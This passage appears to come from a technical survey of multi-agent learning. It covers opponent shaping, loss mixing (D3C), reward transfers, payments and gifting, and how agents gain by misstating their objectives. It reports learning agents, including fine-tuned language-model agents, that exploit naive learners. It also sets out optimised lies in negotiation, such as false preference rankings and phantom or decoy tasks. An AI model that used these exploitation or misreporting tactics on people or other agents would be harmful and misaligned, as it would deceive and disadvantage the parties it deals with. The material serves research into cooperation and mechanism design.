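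A different approach treats the learning itself as a game. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, each move is the choice of a policy for a whole episode, after which the other agent updates. The shaper plays many such sequences and learns by trial and error which policies lead the other agent to learn something useful. It needs no formula for the other agent's update, but M-FOS did observe both players' policies in small games and both players' rewards in the Coin Game. The later SHAPER and the agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) act on their own history of play, and practice against learning opponents gives them the information that disclosure would otherwise have provided.

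Lee, Wang and colleagues went further in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026). Their method, DUOS, trains a network to serve as the agent's learning rule. After each 20-round match, the network takes the agent's own payoffs and the record of play as input and outputs changes to the agent's policy. When deployed, it has no access to the opponent's payoffs, parameters or learning rule. In a five-game tournament, DUOS had the best average score of the four methods that played every game, and it came first in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, however, the network had learned nothing more than ordinary reinforcement learning, and DUOS finished third of five.

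### Cooperation or extortion

The repeated game with p and y shows how a shaper can use another agent's payoffs to take most of the gains from cooperation. Once agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1 earns 5 − 2p and agent 2 earns 3p, so agent 1 earns more the less often it copies. Agent 2's gradient at full cooperation is 2p − 1, so it keeps cooperating as long as p is above ½. At p = 0.6, agent 1 gets 3.8 and agent 2 gets 1.8, whereas steady mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Agent 1 needs V₂ to calculate the threshold, so by disclosing its loss, agent 2 has in effect revealed the worst terms under which it will keep cooperating.

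Agent 2 still gets more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. A shaper that keeps changing its policy can push its opponent below 1. When DUOS played a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds by the end of 50 matches and DUOS in 16%. At those rates, the payoffs in the first section's table give the naive learner about 0.6 per round and DUOS about 4.4. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues had DUOS play its final policy unchanged from the first match, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so the exploitation depended on DUOS changing its policy. Each naive update responds to a policy that DUOS has already replaced by the time the update takes effect. The naive learner also had better information than DUOS, since it computed its gradient from DUOS's exact policy.

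Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, cooperated in 93% of rounds overall and almost always by the end. This is weaker evidence than it looks that selfish shapers cooperate, because Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their two payoffs when they met during training. The rule had therefore learned to play with copies of itself under a shared objective.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, obtained similar exploitation with language models. They trained copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, to play by writing one letter per round in response to prompts that contained the payoff matrix. The opponent updated after each 20-round episode, whereas the shaper updated only after every five episodes and also saw a running count of past outcomes. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, with 1.00 each. When a shaper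 played an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. During training the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. The opponents in this experiment could not negotiate, complain or leave, as agents that communicate in ordinary language might.

The same method helped both agents in the Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag together is best for each but hunting hare alone is safer. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 because most settled on hare. With a shaper, both agents averaged 3.96. The shaper was as self-interested as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the outcome with the highest payoff for the shaper was also the best one for its opponent.

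Two shapers come into conflict in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for a collision and each would most like to go straight while the other swerves. In Hutter's version, both drivers get 30 if they both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. His agents could also predict each other's actions. A LOLA learner that assumed its opponent took steps of size 3 averaged 33.0 against one that assumed steps of size 1, which averaged 9.8. When both learners used the first-order form of the rule and assumed large steps, each went straight, expecting the other to swerve, and they could crash. In the 2026 tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER similarly went straight, DUOS did not yield, and most rounds between them ended in a crash.

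### A game that nobody can shape

Gemp and colleagues describe a game in which shaping has no effect at all. Agent 1 chooses x₁ and agent 2 chooses x₂, both between 0 and 1, and their losses are

f₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ) and f₂ = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ),

where κ is a small positive constant. Each agent pays a modest price for raising its own number and spares the other a much larger loss by doing so. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose 0. With κ = 0.1, each then loses 10, whereas each would lose only 1.9 if both chose about 0.95.

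Agent 2's gradient is 2x₂ whatever agent 1 does, so the mixed derivative ∇₁∇₂f₂ is zero, and so are the shaping and anticipation terms. LOLA, LookAhead and SOS therefore all behave like naive learning here and converge to the bad equilibrium. Looking further ahead doesn't help, since an agent that foresees the other's choice of 0 still does best by choosing 0. Even if both agents know both losses completely, they have no way to use that knowledge. A better outcome requires changing what at least one agent minimises, or making one agent's choice depend on the other's.

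### A planner who pays the agents

A third party can change the agents' incentives from outside. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, add a planner that watches the agents play, hands out extra rewards and fines, and tries to maximise V, the sum of the agents' original payoffs. The planner's parameters θₚ affect V only through what the agents learn, so it looks one step ahead, as a LOLA learner does. Its approximate gradient is

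Σᵢ ηᵢ(∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)∇ᵢV,

where Vᵢᵖ is the expected payment to agent i and ηᵢ is that agent's step size. This has the same structure as LOLA's shaping term, with the total payoff in place of the shaper's own. The planner learns to make payments that push each agent's next update in the direction that raises the total.

The experiments used two learners in one-shot games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earned an agent exactly 1 more than cooperating, so a bonus for cooperation or a fine for defection would reverse the incentive if it were above 1. The planner's objective penalized both bonuses and fines, and which total is smaller depends on how often the agents already cooperate. If they cooperate a quarter of the time, a bonus of 1.1 averages 0.28 per agent per round and a fine of 1.1 averages 0.83. If they cooperate 95% of the time, the bonus averages 1.05 and the fine 0.06. The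 planner learned to reward cooperation at first and then switch to fining defection, and payments fell towards zero as defection became rare.

With the planner, the learners came to cooperate in all three games that Baumann and colleagues tried, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, but they failed to do so without it. When the researchers switched the planner off, cooperation survived in some games and collapsed in others. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt even without payments, but in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma selfish learners have a reason to defect as soon as the fines stop. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) extended the experiments to a Prisoner's Dilemma with more players and to the Coin Game.

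The planner's rule requires the agents' policy parameters and gradients, which Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have reason to conceal. The planner can instead estimate the policies from the agents' actions, but it still has to know the total payoff it is trying to raise. If it knew every agent's reward and could pay without limit, it could pay each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards. Every agent would then be maximising the total, and the planner would not need to predict anyone's learning.

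## What happens when agents add one another's losses to their own?

Suppose each agent in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma trains on a mixed payoff of 1 − w times its own payoff plus w times the other agent's. Two cooperators still get 3 each, and two defectors still get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0, so the defector's mixed payoff is 5(1 − w) and the cooperator's is 5w. Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w), or w ≥ 0.4. Against a defector, the condition is 5w ≥ 1, or w ≥ 0.2. Cooperation therefore becomes dominant once w reaches 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent does best by choosing the opposite of the other's action, as in Chicken, and one ends up exploiting the other.

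Now suppose agent 2 sets w to 0.5 while agent 1 keeps it at zero. Agent 2 cooperates whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1 defects, so agent 2 earns 0 and agent 1 earns 5. Agent 2 has still learned the best action for its mixed payoff, which is 2.5 and would fall to 1 if it defected, but its principal gets nothing. The two principals therefore face the same Prisoner's Dilemma when they decide whether to let their agents mix. Each gets 3 if both agents mix and 1 if neither does. If only one agent mixes, its principal gets 0 and the other principal gets 5.

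### How much mixing a game needs

The price of anarchy measures how much worse off a group is when its members act selfishly. It is the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total loss. In the previous section's game that nobody can shape, with κ = 0.1, the two agents' total loss is 20 at equilibrium but could be as low as 3.8, so the price of anarchy is about 5.3.

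Mixing works in that game even though shaping does not. If each agent puts weight w on the other's loss, agent 1 controls only the (1 − w)x₁² + w/(x₁² + κ) part of its mixed loss, which is lowest when x₁² = √(w/(1 − w)) − κ. With w = 0.1, each agent's loss drops from 10 to 3.2. It reaches its minimum of 1.9 only when w = 0.5, where each agent weights both losses equally.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much concern for the group a game requires. They add a multiple of the total payoff to every player's own payoff, and define the selfishness level as the smallest multiple that makes the best outcome a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the level is 2. An agent that receives its own payoff plus twice the total weights the two payoffs 3 to 2, which is w = 0.4 again. In the game with κ, the level is infinite because no finite multiple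 makes an agent weight both losses equally. Apt and Schäfer also found infinite levels in the Tragedy of the Commons. Mixing can help even when the level is infinite, since w = 0.1 removes more than four-fifths of the avoidable loss in the game with κ.

Designers often set the weights by hand. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a weighted sum of an agent's own reward and the others' rewards, an idea from social psychology, and combines it with a preference for fairness. OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2, used a single "team spirit" parameter, which its developers raised from 0.3 to 1 during training.

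### D3C: learning the weights

In D3C, short for "decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise", the agents learn the weights themselves. Agent j divides its loss fⱼ among all the agents, itself included, in shares Aⱼ₁, …, Aⱼₙ that are never negative and add up to 1. Agent i then trains on the shares that it has been given:

gᵢ = A₁ᵢf₁ + A₂ᵢf₂ + … + Aₙᵢfₙ.

The shares form a matrix in which agent j controls row j, and column i contains the weights in the loss that agent i minimises. Each row adds up to 1, so the mixed losses have the same total as the original ones. A column doesn't have to add up to 1. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, agent 1 minimises 0.9f₁ + 0.3f₂ + 0.5f₃, where the weights add up to 1.7.

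Each agent in this scheme chooses how much weight the others must give its loss, rather than how much weight it gives theirs. Gemp and colleagues compare this to stealing, because an agent that hands over part of a positive loss makes itself better off and the recipient worse off, and the recipient can't refuse. They also tried letting each agent choose which losses to take on, but this made little progress in their Prisoner's Dilemma.

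The agents adjust their shares to lower the price of anarchy. Calculating it exactly would require the worst equilibrium and the best outcome of the whole game, which is intractable in general. D3C therefore considers only the short line of joint strategies between the agents' current position and the one that their next gradient step would bring them to. For a small enough step Δt, and up to terms of order Δt², the price of anarchy on this line is at most the largest, over all agents i, of

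1 + Δt · max(0, (dgᵢ/dt)/gᵢ + ‖∇ᵢgᵢ‖²/(μ̄gᵢ)).

Here dgᵢ/dt is the rate at which agent i's mixed loss changes while all the agents learn, ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's own parameters, and μ̄ is a constant that the user sets. If μ̄ is large, the last term is negligible, and the bound depends on the agent whose loss is rising fastest in proportion to its size. If that loss rises from 2.00 to 2.02 in one step, the bound is 1.01. If every agent's loss is falling fast enough, the bound is 1, which means that selfishness adds nothing to the agents' losses along this line.

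The proof assumes positive losses whose gradients do not change too abruptly. It builds on Roughgarden's theory of "smooth" games, in which a limit on how much players can harm one another also limits the price of anarchy. Gemp and colleagues do not expect the bound to be tight in general.

Each agent follows the gradient of gᵢ with its strategy and, at the same time, updates its row of shares:

Aᵢ ← Aᵢ − η∇[max(0, dgᵢ/dt + ε) − ν ln Aᵢᵢ].

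The gradient is with respect to the shares, η is a step size, and ε and ν are constants. The logarithm pulls the agent back towards keeping its whole loss. This rule no longer divides by gᵢ, partly so that it also works with negative losses. Gemp and colleagues argue that dropping the division matters little, because a ratio is a fragile measure. Adding the same constant to every agent's loss does not change the equilibria, but it can bring the price of anarchy close to 1 or make it arbitrarily large.

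The rule changes an agent's shares when its loss is rising. When the loss is falling, only the logarithm affects them. Gemp and colleagues liken this to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for repeated games that keeps an action after a good result and switches after a bad one. D3C applies the same idea to trends in the loss.

Their two-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows when the shift begins. Each player chooses a degree of cooperation x, and the losses are

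f₁ = x₁² + (1 − x₂)² and f₂ = x₂² + (1 − x₁)².

Selfish gradient learners go to x₁ = x₂ = 0 and lose 1 each, whereas each would lose only ½ at the best outcome, x₁ = x₂ = ½. If both start at the same high value of x, their losses fall at first as they cooperate less. Each loss changes at the rate 4x(1 − 2x), so it starts to rise as soon as x drops below ½. From then on, D3C agents change their shares. In the run that Gemp and colleagues illustrate, both agents began by minimising their own loss and ended by minimising the average of the two.

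In most reinforcement learning, agents cannot differentiate one another's losses, so each D3C agent tries a small random change to its shares, keeps it for a random number of training steps, and moves its shares the opposite way if its returns got worse. After every action, each agent broadcasts its reward so that the others can compute their mixed rewards. Sending one number takes much less data than sending a network's parameters, but the method works as intended only if each agent reports its true reward.

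### Five experiments

The first experiment used a traffic network in which four drivers travel from S to E, two through A and two through B, and each trip takes 65 minutes. Then a shortcut opens from A to B. One set of travel times that fits the reported figures is 10 minutes times the number of drivers on S–A and B–E, 45 minutes on A–E and S–B regardless of traffic, and zero on the shortcut. A driver who switches to S–A–B–E while the others keep their routes takes 50 minutes. But once all four have switched, the trip takes 80 minutes, and a driver who went back alone would need 85. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. Selfish gradient learners ended up at 80 minutes, while D3C drivers averaged close to 65. D3C also produced shorter trips on average in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

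In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player decides separately how far to cooperate with each of the other nine. A player does best when the others all cooperate with it and defect against one another. At the Nash equilibrium every player loses 9, and the best they can all achieve is a loss of 8.1, so the price of anarchy is 10/9. D3C agents converged to the best outcome in 1,000 runs from random starting points. The gap in this game is small, but D3C also closed the larger gap in the two-player version, where the price of anarchy is 2.

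The other three experiments used reinforcement learning. In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two prey around a table. The prey being chased can escape only if the other moves out of its way. The prey that moves aside receives a penalty of 0.01, while the penalty for being caught is 1. Prey trained with D3C came close to the highest possible total return. In the Coin Game, D3C agents also approached the returns of agents trained on the total reward, though not steadily. In one run they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again. Both agents put more weight on their own rewards during the period when they stopped cooperating. Such swings appeared under many settings of the algorithm.

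In the game Cleanup, five agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a river. D3C raised both the total reward and the individual rewards above those of selfish learners. When Gemp and colleagues instead trained agents to maximize the total reward, three always ate while two cleaned the river and earned nothing. D3C agents took turns, and all five earned something.

Full sharing can be even harder on individuals. In another small game, agent 1 has the loss x₁² and agent 2 has the loss x₂² − 1.1x₁². The total falls without limit as x₁ grows, so agents that minimise it would drive agent 1's loss to infinity. D3C stopped with a loss of about 1.08 for agent 1 and −1.16 for agent 2. D3C can also keep most sharing between allies. In a simulated election with two candidates in each of two parties, every candidate kept about 0.46 of its loss and gave about 0.46 to its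 party colleague and 0.04 to each opponent.

### What D3C guarantees

Gemp and colleagues wanted a mechanism that is efficient, budget-balanced, individually rational and incentive compatible. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no mechanism can have all four properties in every case, so they aimed to approximate them. They guarantee only budget balance, which follows from the rule that every row adds up to 1.

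D3C encourages efficiency by lowering the local bound, but agents can still settle on a poor outcome. Gemp and colleagues describe a two-player game whose total loss has two local minima, −1 and −0.75. Even agents that share their losses equally from the start end up at −0.75, the worse minimum, in about three runs out of seven.

To make the mechanism attractive to individual agents, D3C starts each one with a mix that is 99% its own loss and lets it change that mix only when its mixed loss rises. The pull back towards selfishness could also help, but the experiments set it to zero or nearly zero. Agents did better with D3C than without it in the games tested, but that doesn't guarantee they always will.

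Gemp and colleagues use "incentive compatibility" to mean that the resulting behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, not that agents gain nothing by misreporting. They prove this for a narrow class of games with convex losses, unrestricted strategies and limited interaction between the players' choices. They take the mixed losses as given, so their proof doesn't show that a principal would lose by keeping its agent out of the scheme.

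The many-player Prisoner's Dilemma experiment includes such a holdout. With nine D3C agents and one selfish agent, the nine cooperate among themselves and defect against the tenth. Each of the nine loses about 8.1 and the holdout about 9.9, which is more than the 9 it would lose if everyone were selfish. This is the opposite of the two-agent example above, in which the holdout earned 5. The results differ because the agents here can withhold cooperation from one player while continuing to cooperate with the rest. Unusually, the holdout in this game also loses more when the others cooperate with one another.

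### From training signals to payments

A holdout can profit because D3C changes only the losses that agents train on. It transfers no money, so each principal still receives its agent's original payoff. Other methods differ from D3C in what the agents exchange and who pays for it.

| Method | What agents exchange | Where the reward comes from | Why a selfish agent would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss mixing (D3C) | Their rewards and the shares assigned to each agent | Existing losses, divided differently for training only | It may do better than if everyone were selfish, though it may do better still if only the others mix |
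| Reward-transfer contract | Fixed shares of all future rewards | The agents' own rewards | The recipients now profit from helping it |
| Conditional payments | Payments for particular actions | The payer's own rewards | The payer buys behaviour worth more to it than the price |
| Gifting | Rewards sent during play | The giver's rewards, or a fixed budget from outside | A gift may encourage the recipient to take a risk that helps both |
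| Learned incentives (LIO) | Rewards set by a trained function | New reward for the recipient, with a cost in the giver's training objective | The giver profits from the recipient's changed behaviour |
| Suggestion sharing | Proposed actions | No reward is added or moved | It has no selfish reason, because the method assumes a common goal |

A contract can turn the mixed payoffs in the opening example into real earnings. If the two principals agree to exchange slightly more than 40% of what their agents earn, even a selfish agent prefers to cooperate.

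*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant. It is 0.6 here. Agents can sometimes keep more if they choose who receives the rest. In one of the paper's three-player games, defecting earns a player 1, and cooperating gives 3 to the next player in a ring. If each player divides what it gives equally between the other two, it has to give away two-fifths of its reward. If each gives only to the player whose choice affects it, a quarter is enough. The method requires a binding contract and a transferable reward that all the players value equally. Two firms can exchange money in this way, but they can't exchange a robot's reward for arriving on time unless they first put a price on it.

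Finding the threshold in games with many steps takes experiments. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, first trained agents to be selfish and then made them exchange more and more of their rewards. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In one set of results, the group's average reward was 208 when agents kept 46% of their own rewards, 295 when they kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. Keeping less than that brought no further improvement. Sharing more than necessary may also make some agents "lazy", because when all agents receive the same team reward, each finds it hard to tell what its own actions contributed.

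A contract that takes effect only if both principals sign raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3, so both have a reason to sign. But one of them might do better by promising a share of its earnings without getting one in return. Suppose agent 1 promises 30% of its earnings to agent 2. Agent 1 still defects. Agent 2 gets 1.5 by cooperating (30% of 5) and 1.3 by defecting (its own 1 plus 30% of agent 1's), so it cooperates. Agent 1 keeps 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Both principals do better than under mutual defection, but each would prefer to be the one who gives, and their combined payoff is 5 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

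Payments for specific actions lead to similar bargains. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies no-regret learners whose owners decide in advance what their agents will pay one another after each outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, agent 1 could pay agent 2 slightly more than 1 whenever agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2 would then learn to cooperate even though agent 1 defects, and agent 1 would keep almost 4. The paper proves that in a wide range of games at least one owner gains by introducing payments, so an arrangement without them is unstable. In two-player games, equilibrium payments leave neither owner worse off than without payments.

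When agents add one another's losses to their own, people outside the group can end up worse off. Kolumbus and colleagues analyse second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding agents that pay one another in these auctions can reach full collusion. The bidders then capture nearly all the value, and the seller's revenue falls towards zero.

Owners in that model need to know one another's payoffs to pay for the right actions. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) removes this requirement. Each player promises payments that the others receive only if they keep to an agreed strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each agent can promise the other a sum p for cooperating. The sum must be at least 5 − 3 = 2 to remove the temptation to defect. A payer would lose 3 if the other agent defected, so it is willing to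 pay up to 3. It can work out this limit from its own payoffs. With any p between 2 and 3, both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3.

Liu and colleagues prove that such promises can support the outcome with the highest total payoff in every game whose payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions. They also give a learning procedure in which agents use only the payoffs and payments they observe. But a player might cancel its promises and change its action at the same time, and in some two-player games this possibility rules out the best outcome under any payment plan. In every finite game, a mediator can solve this problem by offering each player the payments and the agreed strategy as a single binding package, though the players then depend on a third party. Even without a mediator, somebody has to hold the money until it is clear who kept to the agreement.

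### Gifts and learned incentives

Agents can also decide during play whether to reward one another. Lupu and Precup proposed this in 2020 under the name "gifting", which lets an agent send a reward to another agent as one of its actions. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses as much as the recipient gains. In the other version, each agent has a gift budget for each episode, and giving reduces that budget but not the agent's own reward. Someone outside the game therefore has to supply the gifts.

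Gifts help most when agents avoid a good outcome because it is risky, as in the Stag Hunt. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) found that agents able to give gifts did so early in training. This made hunting together less risky, and the agents then learned to do it. In repeated games, gifts can also create new equilibria in which an agent acts well only while it receives gifts.

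Zero-sum gifts can follow the same arithmetic as D3C. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent decides at every step what fraction of its reward to give to each of the others, and the fractions add up to 1. Each fraction represents the agent's relationship with the recipient, so it can change from one step to the next.

Selfish agents find it hard to learn that rewarding others can increase their own reward. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. If the agent at the door gave its partner 2 points for pulling the lever, it would net 8 and its partner 1. But ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only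 with rewards from the same episode, and the recipient may need many episodes to change its behaviour, so the giver loses points immediately and benefits much later, if at all.

Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a separate function that turns the other agents' actions into rewards for them. It works in four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive both their ordinary rewards and the incentives.
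2. Each recipient updates its policy to increase the sum of the two.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each giver calculates how its incentives changed the recipients' updates and how those updates changed its own return. It then adjusts the function to raise that return minus a charge for the incentives it gave.

This is a form of opponent shaping that works through rewards instead of actions, and it requires similar information. The giver needs the recipients' parameters and gradients, or estimates of these based on the recipients' observations, actions and rewards. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma. In Escape Room, LIO agents consistently found the best outcome.

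The charge affects only how the giver's incentive function learns, and does not reduce the reward that the giver's policy receives, so incentives add to the total reward. Gemp and colleagues object that this leaves the source of the extra reward unexplained. Yang and colleagues had also reported that ordinary learners failed in a simplified Cleanup game, but when Gemp and colleagues tested ordinary learners in that game, the learners came close to the maximum, as did D3C. Results from this game are therefore weak evidence that agents need incentives or loss mixing to cooperate.

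### Cooperating without one another's rewards

Most of these methods reveal something about the agents' rewards, which principals may want to keep private. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2024) gives the example of households that share an electricity grid. Each would pay less if the others used less power at peak times, but none wants to disclose its daily routine or how much it values a warm house.

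In a method by Jin and colleagues, each agent learns how it would like every other agent to act and sends this as a suggestion, in the form of probabilities over that agent's actions. Each agent then trains to increase its own return while keeping its policy close to what the others have suggested. Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting objective is a lower bound on the group's total return, so increasing it raises the minimum total return the group is guaranteed. In their experiments, sharing suggestions worked about as well as sharing value estimates or policies.

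Suggestions still carry some information about objectives, because an agent suggests what would benefit it. The method also assumes that the agents' designers want the highest total return. A selfish household would do better to send suggestions and ignore those it receives, and the method does not penalise this.

An agent can avoid communication by judging the others' situations by its own standards, as Morri and colleagues' agents do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tested what happens when those standards don't fit the others. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, apples were worth 2 to two of the agents and 1 to the rest. Agents that could not observe this valued everyone's apples at their own rate, so they were off by a factor of two for some of the others. Their concern for the others was still useful. Agents that could see the true values tended slightly to leave the cleaning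 to those who valued apples less, but the results varied too much between runs to confirm this. The mismatch in values was mild, since all five agents wanted apples.

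## What does an agent gain by misstating its objective?

Three agents must choose between two options, X and Y. They agree to report what each option is worth to them, add up the reports and take the option with the higher total. X is worth 5 to agent 1 and nothing to the others. Y is worth 3 to agent 2, 1 to agent 3 and nothing to agent 1. If all three are honest, X wins by 5 to 4. If agent 2 reports 6 instead of 3, Y wins by 7 to 5 and agent 2 gains 3. Agent 1 loses 5, and the group's true total falls from 5 to 4.

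Any report above 4 would have changed the choice, and agent 3 could have changed it instead by reporting anything above 2. Agent 1 can respond by reporting 10, and agent 2 can then report 100. A cap on reports stops this escalation but not the lying. If no report may exceed 10, all three agents report 10 for their favourite, Y wins by 20 to 10, and the sum only reflects how many agents favour each option. Adding up the reports gives no agent a reason to be honest, but suitable payments can remove the gain from lying.

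### Losses have no fixed scale

Agent 2's behaviour would never contradict its lie. A gradient learner with the loss 2f and half the step size makes the same updates as one with the loss f. Someone who watches agent 2 learn may work out which outcomes it prefers, and how strongly relative to one another, but not whether Y is worth 3 or 6 to it. Unless the agents share a unit such as money, that question may have no right answer, because a designer can multiply a reward function by any positive number without changing what the agent should do.

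Loss mixing has the same weakness. Suppose two agents jointly set a number z, and their losses are z² and (z − 1)². The sum is lowest at z = ½, where each agent's loss is ¼. If agent 2 reports three times its true loss, the sum is lowest at z = ¾. Agent 2's true loss falls to 1/16 and agent 1's rises to 9/16. Agent 2 does better still by misreporting its optimum. If it reports (z − 2)², the sum is lowest at z = 1, where agent 2's true loss is zero. A dishonest agent in D3C could distort the rewards it broadcasts in either way.

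Rescaling everyone's reports to the same range prevents agents from exaggerating how much they care, but it also discards true differences between them. In the choice between X and Y, rescaling turns every non-zero value into 1, which produces the head count again.

### Bargaining with distorted preferences

Two bargaining agents can use a rule whose outcome doesn't depend on the scale of either agent's utilities. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Doubling one agent's utilities doubles this product for every deal, so the rule still picks the same one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) write in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* that the outcome should not depend on whether an agent counts in dollars or in cents.

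The shape of a utility function still matters, and agents can lie about that too. Suppose two agents divide one hour of computing time. Agent 1 gets x hours, which are worth √x to it because the first minutes help it most. Agent 2 gets the rest and values every minute equally. The product of their utilities, √x(1 − x), is highest at x = ⅓, so an honest agent 1 gets 20 minutes. If agent 1 also claims to value every minute equally, the product becomes x(1 − x), which is highest at x = ½, and agent 1 gets 30 minutes.

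Crawford and Varian analysed this kind of distortion in 1979, and Sobel extended the analysis to several goods in 1981. With a single good, an agent's best lie doesn't depend on what the other agent reports. Agent 1's share grows with the ratio u′(x)/u(x), its declared marginal utility divided by its declared utility. For any utility function that starts at zero and has no increasing returns, this ratio is at most 1/x, and a linear function reaches that limit at every x. Each agent therefore does best to declare a linear utility function, and they split the hour equally whatever their true preferences are. The lies waste none of the hour, but an agent with diminishing returns gets a smaller share if it tells the truth.

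When agents divide several kinds of goods, an agent can also lie about its priorities. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) describes a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5, while the woman values apples at $10 and doesn't want oranges. If both are honest, a fair and efficient deal gives her two apples and him everything else, so each gets fruit they value at $20. If she claims to like all fruit equally, she can offer him all the oranges in return for all the apples. She then gets $30 worth of fruit and he gets $15 worth, but he believes they split it evenly.

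Her lie lets her present giving up something she doesn't want as a concession. An agent can also do this when both sides secretly want the same thing. For example, a seller with a full warehouse and a buyer in a hurry both prefer early delivery. If the seller notices this first, it can describe early delivery as a burden and ask for a higher price in return for agreeing to it.

Gratch and colleagues treat choosing a lie as an optimisation problem. The liar looks for the false preferences that gain it the most while the resulting deal still looks fair and efficient to the other party. They assume that each party ranks the issues and values each issue at its rank. If all issues have the same number of possible divisions, the best lie is to claim the same ranking as the other party. This lie is plausible to human negotiators, who tend to assume that the other side's interests oppose theirs.

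Suppose a liar and its opponent negotiate over five divisible issues, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the liar and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the opponent. An honest deal gives each party its two favourite issues and half of the middle one, for 10.5 each. If the liar claims to have the same ranking as the opponent, an even split appears to be worth 7.5 to each. The liar can then ask for the three issues it values most and three-eighths of the next, which are worth 7.5 on its declared values but 12.75 on its true ones, leaving the opponent with 7.5. Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 pairs of rankings of five issues and found that lying never hurt the liar. With divisible issues, it always helped unless the two true rankings were the same. In a separate study, people were more satisfied with a deal from a lying agent than with the same deal from an honest one.

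To tell this lie, an agent must first learn the other party's priorities, so a negotiator that discloses them honestly helps a dishonest partner deceive it. *Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds no principled way to get rid of liars when utilities are hidden. It suggests looking for the bargaining rule that keeps the returns to lying low and the gains from trade high. It also notes that many bargains are repeated, so a successful liar may later face more scepticism or a damaged reputation.

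### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

Agents have less room to lie if they declare lists of tasks instead of utilities. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model, everyone knows what any set of tasks costs, and only the lists are private. For example, two postmen each start with a sack of letters and may exchange letters before they leave, and each wants to walk as little as possible. An agent's gain from a deal is the cost of its original tasks minus the cost of the tasks it ends up with, and the agents choose the deal that maximises the product of their apparent gains.

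A postman can hide a letter or declare one that doesn't exist. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an invented task a phantom if the liar cannot produce it and a decoy if the liar can, for instance by writing a letter on the spot.

Suppose both postmen have letters for a near house, 1 mile from the post office, and a far house, 2 miles away in the other direction. Alone, each would walk 6 miles. If they are honest, they are assigned one house each at random. The one who gets the near house walks 2 miles and the other walks 4, so each expects to walk 3 miles.

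Agent 1 can do better by hiding its letter for the near house. Its remaining letter appears to require a 4-mile walk, so going to the far house would save it nothing. The only split that benefits both agents sends agent 1 on the 2-mile walk to the near house, where it also delivers the hidden letter. Agent 1 can also declare a phantom letter for a third house, 4 miles out and beyond the near one. Agent 2 won't accept that 8-mile round trip, because its own letters take only 6, so agent 1 gets that side of town and turns back after the near house. Agent 2 cannot find out that nobody visited the third house.

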